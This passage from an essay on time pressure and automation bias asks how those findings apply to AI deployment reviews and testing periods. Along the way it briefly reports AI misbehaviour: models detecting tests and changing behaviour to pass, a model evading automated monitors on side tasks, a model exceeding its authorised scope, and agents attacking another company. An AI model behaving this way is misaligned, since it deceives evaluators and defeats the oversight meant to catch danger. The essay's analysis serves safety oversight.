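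*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides more detailed evidence. Online volunteers chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some volunteers saw its advice before they answered. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. To create time pressure, the researchers put timers on the screen, including one with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. Volunteers could take longer, but the timer then turned red.

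In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice came first, they accepted bad advice (second-best or wrong) 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But people kept working fast after the timers disappeared, so the blocks without timers weren't a clean comparison. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore gave each of 316 people either timers throughout or none.

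| AI advice | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Bad advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| Before answering | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Before answering | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

The score gives full credit for the best medicine and half for the second-best, so the AI alone would score 70%. When the advice came first, timers raised the share of bad advice that people accepted from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). The AI gave bad advice on 40% of puzzles, so timers added about seven bad answers per 100 puzzles.

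Even so, scores fell by only 3 points among people who saw the advice first, compared with 15 among people who had no AI. The AI was right often enough that hurried people did much better with its advice than without it. The advice could leave them worse off if the AI were less accurate, or if a single wrong answer could do great harm.

Trained staff may behave differently from volunteers solving puzzles. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being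 the level that one kind of DNA test requires.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. Half of these switches happened under the countdown, so there was no sign that time pressure made automation bias more common, but with so few cases, the countdown could have raised or lowered the true rate by about 4 percentage points. The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong answers, and it reduced their average error both with and without the countdown.

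When experts did switch wrongly, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the errors varied so much from case to case that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI in general under time pressure. Their reliance averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it (p < 0.01), on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). This measure counts any change between an expert's two estimates, even a change away from the AI's figure, so it would also rise if hurried estimates were more erratic. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same data with a statistical model that takes direction into account and also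 found that the AI had more influence under time pressure, although the experts' first estimates still counted for slightly more than the AI's.

### Which answer comes first

Results from other experiments conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own may explain some of the conflict. A person who sees the AI's answer first needs time to find a reason to reject it, while one who has already decided needs time to be persuaded to change their mind. In both cases, time pressure would make people more likely to keep the first answer.

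*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, people saw an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. In the other, people made an initial decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to change their minds and accept it.

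Swaroop and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. With timers running, people accepted more bad advice when it came first (59%) than when it came second (44%). But timers also seem to have slightly increased acceptance of bad advice that came second, while the explanation predicts a decrease.

In a 2022 baggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Salatino and colleagues cite the experiment because participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Both descriptions can be right if participants followed a lot of bad advice under both time limits, but less of it under the shorter one.

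Employers could ask people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, this took 14 seconds longer per puzzle with timers running, and scores were not reliably higher. The extra time may be worthwhile for people who often accept bad advice. In an exploratory analysis, these volunteers averaged 70% on hard puzzles when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. Volunteers who seldom accepted bad advice gained little from answering first.

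This remedy works for a diagnosis or a grade, which a person can give in a few seconds, but not for a long piece of code, because a programmer who has already written the code doesn't need the agent.

### Accountability and higher stakes

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. This agrees with the experiment at Fort Bliss, where trainees missed fewer signals when officers came to check their work. Accountable people expect to have to justify their decisions whether or not anyone is in the room, so accountability is more like having an evaluator present than having a visitor present.

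What people are accountable for probably matters a great deal. If a manager counts only how many items each person clears in an hour, accepting everything is the easiest way to look good. Modern AI systems may also weaken the effect of accountability, because many supply a plausible explanation with each answer, and someone who expects to justify a decision could repeat that explanation without testing it.

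None of the experiments on AI output described above compared people who had an observer or visitor present with people who worked alone. Dissanayake and colleagues did record all their participants, using smart glasses that filmed what they saw and tracked their gaze, and also captured their screens and keystrokes. Because there was no unrecorded group, it's unclear whether the recording helped, but participants still missed most of the silent defects.

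The same participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the next three, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. Feedback could explain the improvement, but so could practice, since everyone got the feedback at the same point.

Higher stakes also give people a reason to be careful, with mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers, and they were more willing to withhold judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but deferred more to wrong advice, although the increase in deference was only a trend. It is plausible because someone who fears making a mistake and can't judge the answer may see the AI as the safer choice. Harkins's mere effort theory implies something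 similar, since extra effort corrects a wrong first response only when people know the right one.

### Review load

AI systems can put people under time pressure even without a deadline, by producing more work than people have time to check. Suppose a team reviews 20 code changes a day and spends 20 minutes on each. One change in ten has a serious flaw, and the reviewers catch 80% of these flaws, so they miss two in a five-day week. If AI tools then double the number of changes and the team has no more hours for review, each change gets ten minutes.

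If the reviewers now catch only 60% of the flaws, they miss eight a week. Output has doubled, but missed flaws have quadrupled, because there are twice as many flaws and the reviewers miss twice the share. To detect this, a firm has to count the flaws that people discover later, allowing for some that take months to appear. Counting approved changes won't work, because that number goes up whether or not the reviews get worse.

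In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of three people with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were about designing better software for this work, so they are evidence of how people experienced it, but not of which approach catches the most errors.

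Another way to reduce the load is to have people check only the AI's low-confidence answers. Xu and colleagues tested versions of this by using the AI's answer when its confidence was high and people's answers when it was low. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The gain was small partly because the AI's confidence was about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones. Reviewers who check only low-confidence answers will therefore miss many of an AI's errors. They also need to check some high-confidence answers, at least to find out how often those are wrong.

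## AI deployment reviews

An AI company's staff test what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work before somebody decides whether to release it. This decision is much bigger than accepting a piece of AI-written code or an AI system's grade, because a single approval covers everything people later do with the model.

Most of the experiments and accidents described so far involved other kinds of work. The argument that they also tell us something about deployment reviews has four premises:

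- Reviewing a model is like searching for rare signals and like reading a long file.
- Reviewers work against dates.
- Other people watch them, including executives who have planned a launch.
- The safeguards that companies already have don't cancel the effects of hurry and observation.

Each premise holds for some parts of a review better than for others.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released on 5 February 2026, describes how one review worked. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, and this one is over 200 pages long. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied a model's safeguards to its dangerous capabilities, so the reviewers had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed either of two thresholds that called for more protection. One was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher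 who works for Anthropic remotely, and the other concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The review went through these steps:

1. Staff tested several snapshots of the model during its training, including versions without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. For each test, they counted the best score that any snapshot achieved.
2. Three teams, one for biology, one for cyber attacks and a new one called Takeoff Intel, summarised their findings in a report.
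3. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report.
4. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. Takeoff Intel then finished the report, and the stress-testing team commented on that version too.
5. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the decision.

The reviewers decided that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither threshold. They couldn't decide this from test scores alone, because the model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out the research threshold. They relied mainly on their impressions of how it handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought that the model, with the tools it had or would soon have, could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Some thought that powerful enough tools might bring it close, and on one test an experimental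 set of tools more than doubled its score.

The evidence on weapons was also less clear than Anthropic wanted. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 still made errors that would have caused the resulting protocols to fail. But Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of who might misuse the model and which capabilities they would need.

### Rare signals and ambiguous evidence

Part of this work resembles a monitor's search. Anthropic used automated audits to assess thousands of transcripts of the model's behaviour, most of them presumably harmless. Someone who reads transcripts all day and rarely finds a bad one might start to require more evidence before reporting one, as people do in baggage searches. Boredom doesn't affect the software that does much of the reading, but the people who rely on it may miss whatever it fails to flag.

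Reviewers can stop for the night, reread a transcript or rerun a test. The vigilance decrement is therefore a poor guide to how they perform in a review that lasts for days, although it might affect someone who reads transcripts for an hour without a break.

The final decision resembles the experiments less. Mackworth's volunteers missed double jumps because the jumps were brief and rare. In the Opus 4.6 review, everyone could read the high scores, and the difficulty was deciding how much they mattered. Reviewers could make a mistake there by setting too strict a criterion for concern, as NASA's managers may have done when they played down the foam strike on Columbia.

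Past releases may also lead reviewers to count fewer things as dangers, much as earlier flights did at NASA. Each model that scores high on a dangerous-capability test and then causes no disaster gives reviewers a reason to worry less about the next high score. Sometimes they will be right to worry less, because the test may have been a poor measure of danger. But the lack of a disaster is weak evidence that a more capable model is safe.

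A model, unlike a double jump on a clock, may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the experiments with rare targets may make the reviewer's job look easier than it is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators worry that models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour to pass. More careful reading won't reveal a problem that the model never showed during the tests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors.

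### Working against a launch date

Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.6 review says that staff used the model itself to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic didn't think this created a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own. But it warned that teams on compressed schedules "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

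This combines hurry with reliance on AI, as in the experiments where people accepted more bad advice when they were timed. A single mistake could also do more damage here. If someone approves a faulty change that makes the testing software record some successful attacks as failures, everyone who later reads the results will think the model is less capable than it is. The stress-testing team could read the report carefully and still miss the fault. Anthropic didn't report that anything like this happened, and its remark shows only that staff were in a hurry, not that the hurry changed the decision.

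*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had gone from allowing months for safety testing to allowing days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of publicly disclosed testing periods by miclchen, partly supports this. Outside testers began work on OpenAI's GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. That September, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had six days with o1-preview.

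| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
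| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | SecureBio | 4 working days |

The last row comes from NPR and the others from miclchen, who compiled the list with the help of an AI model and spot-checked it. Many developers disclose no testing period, so these models may not be typical. The periods don't shrink steadily. METR tested GPT-5 after the Financial Times report and had three times as long with it as with GPT-4.5.

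Even the longest periods in the table are shorter than evaluators recommend. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, advises that assessing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 working days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the same figure for most serious risks. The UK institute had 15% of that time with Opus 4.6.

A tester with a narrow question might need only three days, so a short testing period doesn't always create time pressure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, clearly needed longer. OpenAI had agreed to give it five working days with Astra, and SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment, then got only four days. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January. It expected that developing the experiments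 it wanted would take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment.

Apollo's choice to give no assessment was arguably better than rushing one. But Anthropic released the model anyway, so the missing assessment did no more to stop the release than a favourable one would have. An outside tester who runs out of time is in much the same position as a patent examiner, who has to grant the patent when time runs out.

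Company staff usually have more time to review a model than outsiders do. Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 4.6 throughout training, so its reviewers knew a good deal about the model before the final version existed. This is a strong reason not to treat the table as a measure of how long a whole review takes. However, outsiders are there partly to find what staff have missed, and they have the least time to do it.

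Extra time gave outside investigators at OpenAI a more complete record to work from. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, had planned to spend two days there investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they ended up spending six days over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original two days, they would have had to judge from a worse record. The investigation followed an incident and wasn't delaying a launch, so it was probably easier to extend than a release review.

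### Who watches the reviewers

The chief executive can influence a review without being present, because he makes the final decision with one other person. He also has commercial reasons to want a release. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the company as under pressure to manage Wall Street's expectations while keeping its safety values. On the Greeneville, the technician was reluctant to contradict a captain who had already announced his view. Anthropic's stress-testing team has a clearer duty to disagree than the technician had, because its job is to criticise the report. That should make it easier to object, although the team still works for the person who decides.

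Since September 2026, reviewers have also had to adjust to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. That month, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access.

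METR's six-person team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covered.

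Unlike the Greeneville's guests, who were visitors, embedded evaluators understand the work and can publish criticism of it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it expects these evaluators to track its decisions about how it builds and deploys models. If they do so during a review, the staff have good reason to think that someone will judge how they handle it. In experiments, observers have most often improved monitoring when the people being watched expected to be judged.

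In other ways the METR team is more like a group of colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a co-worker on alignment risks. Those conversations take time and could interrupt someone halfway through a test. A software engineer can usually ask a colleague to come back in an hour, but a submarine's crew could hardly ask that of the captain's guests. The team had been there only about six weeks when Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models at the end of November, so it has had few chances to affect release decisions.

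Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Its role is closer to giving a document a second check than to watching the reviewers work. Anthropic's partnership with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was still at an early stage in October.

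Reviewers may be slower to raise an alarm when executives are watching and quicker when embedded evaluators are. In the experiments with supervisors and cameras, people seemed to make fewer of whichever errors their observers could see. Executives notice a delayed launch at once, but a danger that the reviewers overlooked may take months to appear. Embedded evaluators are there to notice overlooked dangers. Applying this pattern to reviewers is speculative, because it comes from a few experiments on simple tasks and other explanations fit it too.

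The evaluators may also be watched. Reuters reports that discussions about protecting trade secrets included having company employees observe embedded teams as they work. An evaluator being watched for leaks might ask for fewer sensitive documents, which could make a dangerous model harder to find.

Evaluators can feel pressure from the companies they assess even when no one is in the room with them. METR and Redwood said that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Their admission is still unusually direct evidence that a reviewer's relationship with a company can affect the report.

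AFP reported that more than 100 researchers signed a letter in September asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the first condition, since it also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it gets free access to their products and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with staff at those companies. A reviewer who is friends with an evaluator may expect a gentler judgement than a soldier at Fort Bliss expected from a colonel.

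### Safeguards and refusals

Defenders of the present system can point out that a second team, the critics, reviews the testing team's work, and that both teams leave a written record. How much the critics add depends on whether they repeat tests or only read the report. Suppose the testers notice 80% of serious problems. If the critics repeat enough of the tests to find half of the rest, the two teams together catch 90%. If the critics only read the report, they can challenge its reasoning but will rarely find a problem that the testers never recorded. If they find a tenth of the rest, the total is 82%.

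A company can also make its decision depend less on a difficult judgement. Anthropic did this for the research threshold in its review of Opus 4.6. It decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but still prepared the sabotage risk report that its rules would have required if it had. This is probably the best safeguard in the review, because it would work even if hurry had affected the reviewers' judgement, but it didn't cover the weapons threshold.

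The sabotage report came out on 10 February, five days after the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a version dated 11 February and found that its evidence was generally clear and that more analysis would help in some places. Outside criticism after a release can improve the next review or lead a company to add safeguards, but it cannot stop the release.

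The most obvious objection to these concerns about deployment reviews is that companies do sometimes hold models back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report on a Wall Street Journal story. Anthropic had kept its Claude Mythos model from the public for at least four months when *Beware delaying public deployment* discussed the delay. In November Anthropic paused all general releases of new frontier models.

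These refusals rule out the simplest version of the argument, that companies always put the launch date first. The refusals cost the companies money, and Amodei described launch delays as costly. But they don't show how many problems reviewers miss. A screener who stops one bag with a knife in it is willing to stop bags, but may still have let several other knives through. Tests had found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas hurried reviewers are more likely to miss problems that are subtle or would have taken another week of testing to find.

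OpenAI released a later version, Astra 6.2, by late November, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*. The new version may have fixed the fault, in which case the review worked as it should. But the refusal delayed the release by weeks, and whoever reviewed the new version knew that the company had already missed one release date.

### Second readings and miss rates

Researchers can't measure how often reviewers miss serious problems without knowing which approved models had them. A second review of the same evidence can partly substitute for that knowledge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

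This disagreement between two readers doesn't establish that Anthropic missed anything. METR may have applied a looser criterion to the same evidence, and the evidence left room for that. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), part of the same project, that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

Other people can't easily judge who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details could help other companies speed up. He also explains that METR started this work well before the embedded evaluators arrived and did it separately from them,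 so it isn't evidence of what embedding achieves.

Estimating reviewers' miss rate by counting real misses would take many years. Suppose a company reviews 20 models a year, one of which should be refused, and reviewers wrongly approve about a fifth of the models that should be refused. Estimating the miss rate to within 20 percentage points would take about 15 such models, or 15 years, even if every miss were later discovered.

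A company could learn faster by planting known problems in the material its reviewers receive, as researchers do with probe trials in visual searches. If the reviewers missed 4 of 20 planted problems, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would run from about 6% to 44%. That range is wide, but the company could then repeat the test with half the reviewers on a short deadline, or with an embedded evaluator present. The planted problems would have to be realistic, and reviewers might simply get better at finding the kind the company plants.

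### A minimum testing period

One way to relieve time pressure is to forbid companies from using a model too soon. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a "hash" of each new snapshot, a short fingerprint of the exact model. For a fixed number of calendar days afterwards, the developer could use the snapshot only for safety testing. Legislators would initially set the period at 10 days and might raise it to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear.

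The rule would apply when a model is above some minimum level of capability and substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named snapshot early, such as a patched model that could counter a harmful one, to deal with a specific incident. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission.

The hash is useful because it ties the waiting period to a particular version, so a developer couldn't give testers an early snapshot and then deploy a more capable, untested one. The filing date would also let people outside the company see shortcuts, whereas nobody outside the Greeneville could see its captain cut the legs short.

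The rule would cover use inside the company as well as public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. One reason to agree is that a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, as Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to repair its own tests. Under annawang's version, the developer could keep training during the wait. Blocking training would encourage companies to take fewer snapshots for testing, which would make problems harder to find.

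Ten calendar days contain only six to eight working days, less than half of what AEF-1 recommends. The wait would help outside testers only if they received the model on the first day, but the developer could hand it over on the eighth day. People also don't always use extra time well, as Wolfe's group found when it slowed searchers down.

The end of the minimum waiting period could also become a deadline. Once the law allows a company to use a model on day 11, managers will probably plan to start then, much as FDA approvals bunched up before their deadlines. Reviewers who need another week would then have to ask for it.

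Faster development would make this worse. METR estimates that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat. If a company starts a new ten-day wait every five days, it always has two models under review, and the same staff can give each one only half their attention while the company still complies with the law.

The exception for safety testing leaves another gap, because a company could argue that using a model to debug its own evaluation software counts as safety testing. The practice that worried Anthropic in February might then be allowed from the first day.

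Anthropic has adopted a narrower rule, under which it will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News. It has also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and moved technical staff to safety and security projects in the meantime. The extra staff could matter as much as the wait, because they allow more time for each review.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, goes further and calls for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that the large companies already test their models, and that neither tests nor audits necessarily have "any teeth". The same objection applies to a minimum review period, which gives reviewers time to find a problem but doesn't determine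 which problems would stop a release.

A minimum review period is still worth trying, especially if it lasts at least four weeks (20 working days) and gives outside testers access from the first day. Outside testers have said they don't have enough time, so they are the most likely to use the extra time. It would help less with a decision like the one on Opus 4.6, where the reviewers had the scores but weren't sure how to interpret them.

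### Which findings transfer

The ratings below are judgements about how closely a deployment review resembles the situation that produced each finding. They don't estimate how large the effect would be in a review.

| Finding from other work | Transfer to deployment reviews | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less time per case leads to less scrutiny | Well | Outside testers have cut their scope or given no verdict |
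| When time runs out, the default verdict stands | Well for outside testers, partly for staff | A release can go ahead without an outside assessment, but company rules may require staff to rule out a danger |
| Schedule pressure raises the evidence people want before they call something dangerous | Partly | Reviewers face similar ambiguity, but the evidence from Columbia is a single case |
| People in a hurry accept more of an AI's mistakes | Partly | Staff have used a model to repair its own tests in a hurry, but they know more than the volunteers in experiments |
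| Searchers miss a larger share of rare targets | Partly | It fits reading transcripts better than judging a threshold |
| Evaluators reduce some errors | Partly | Embedded evaluators can judge the work, but the experiments used short, simple tasks |
| Junior people don't contradict a superior | Partly | The chief executive decides, but a separate team has the job of criticising |
| Visitors block displays and interrupt | Poorly | Reviewers can usually postpone a conversation and return to the file |
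| Detection falls during a long watch | Poorly | Reviewers can take breaks and look again |
| Time limits of a few seconds reduce accuracy | Poorly | Reviewers have days and can choose what to leave out |
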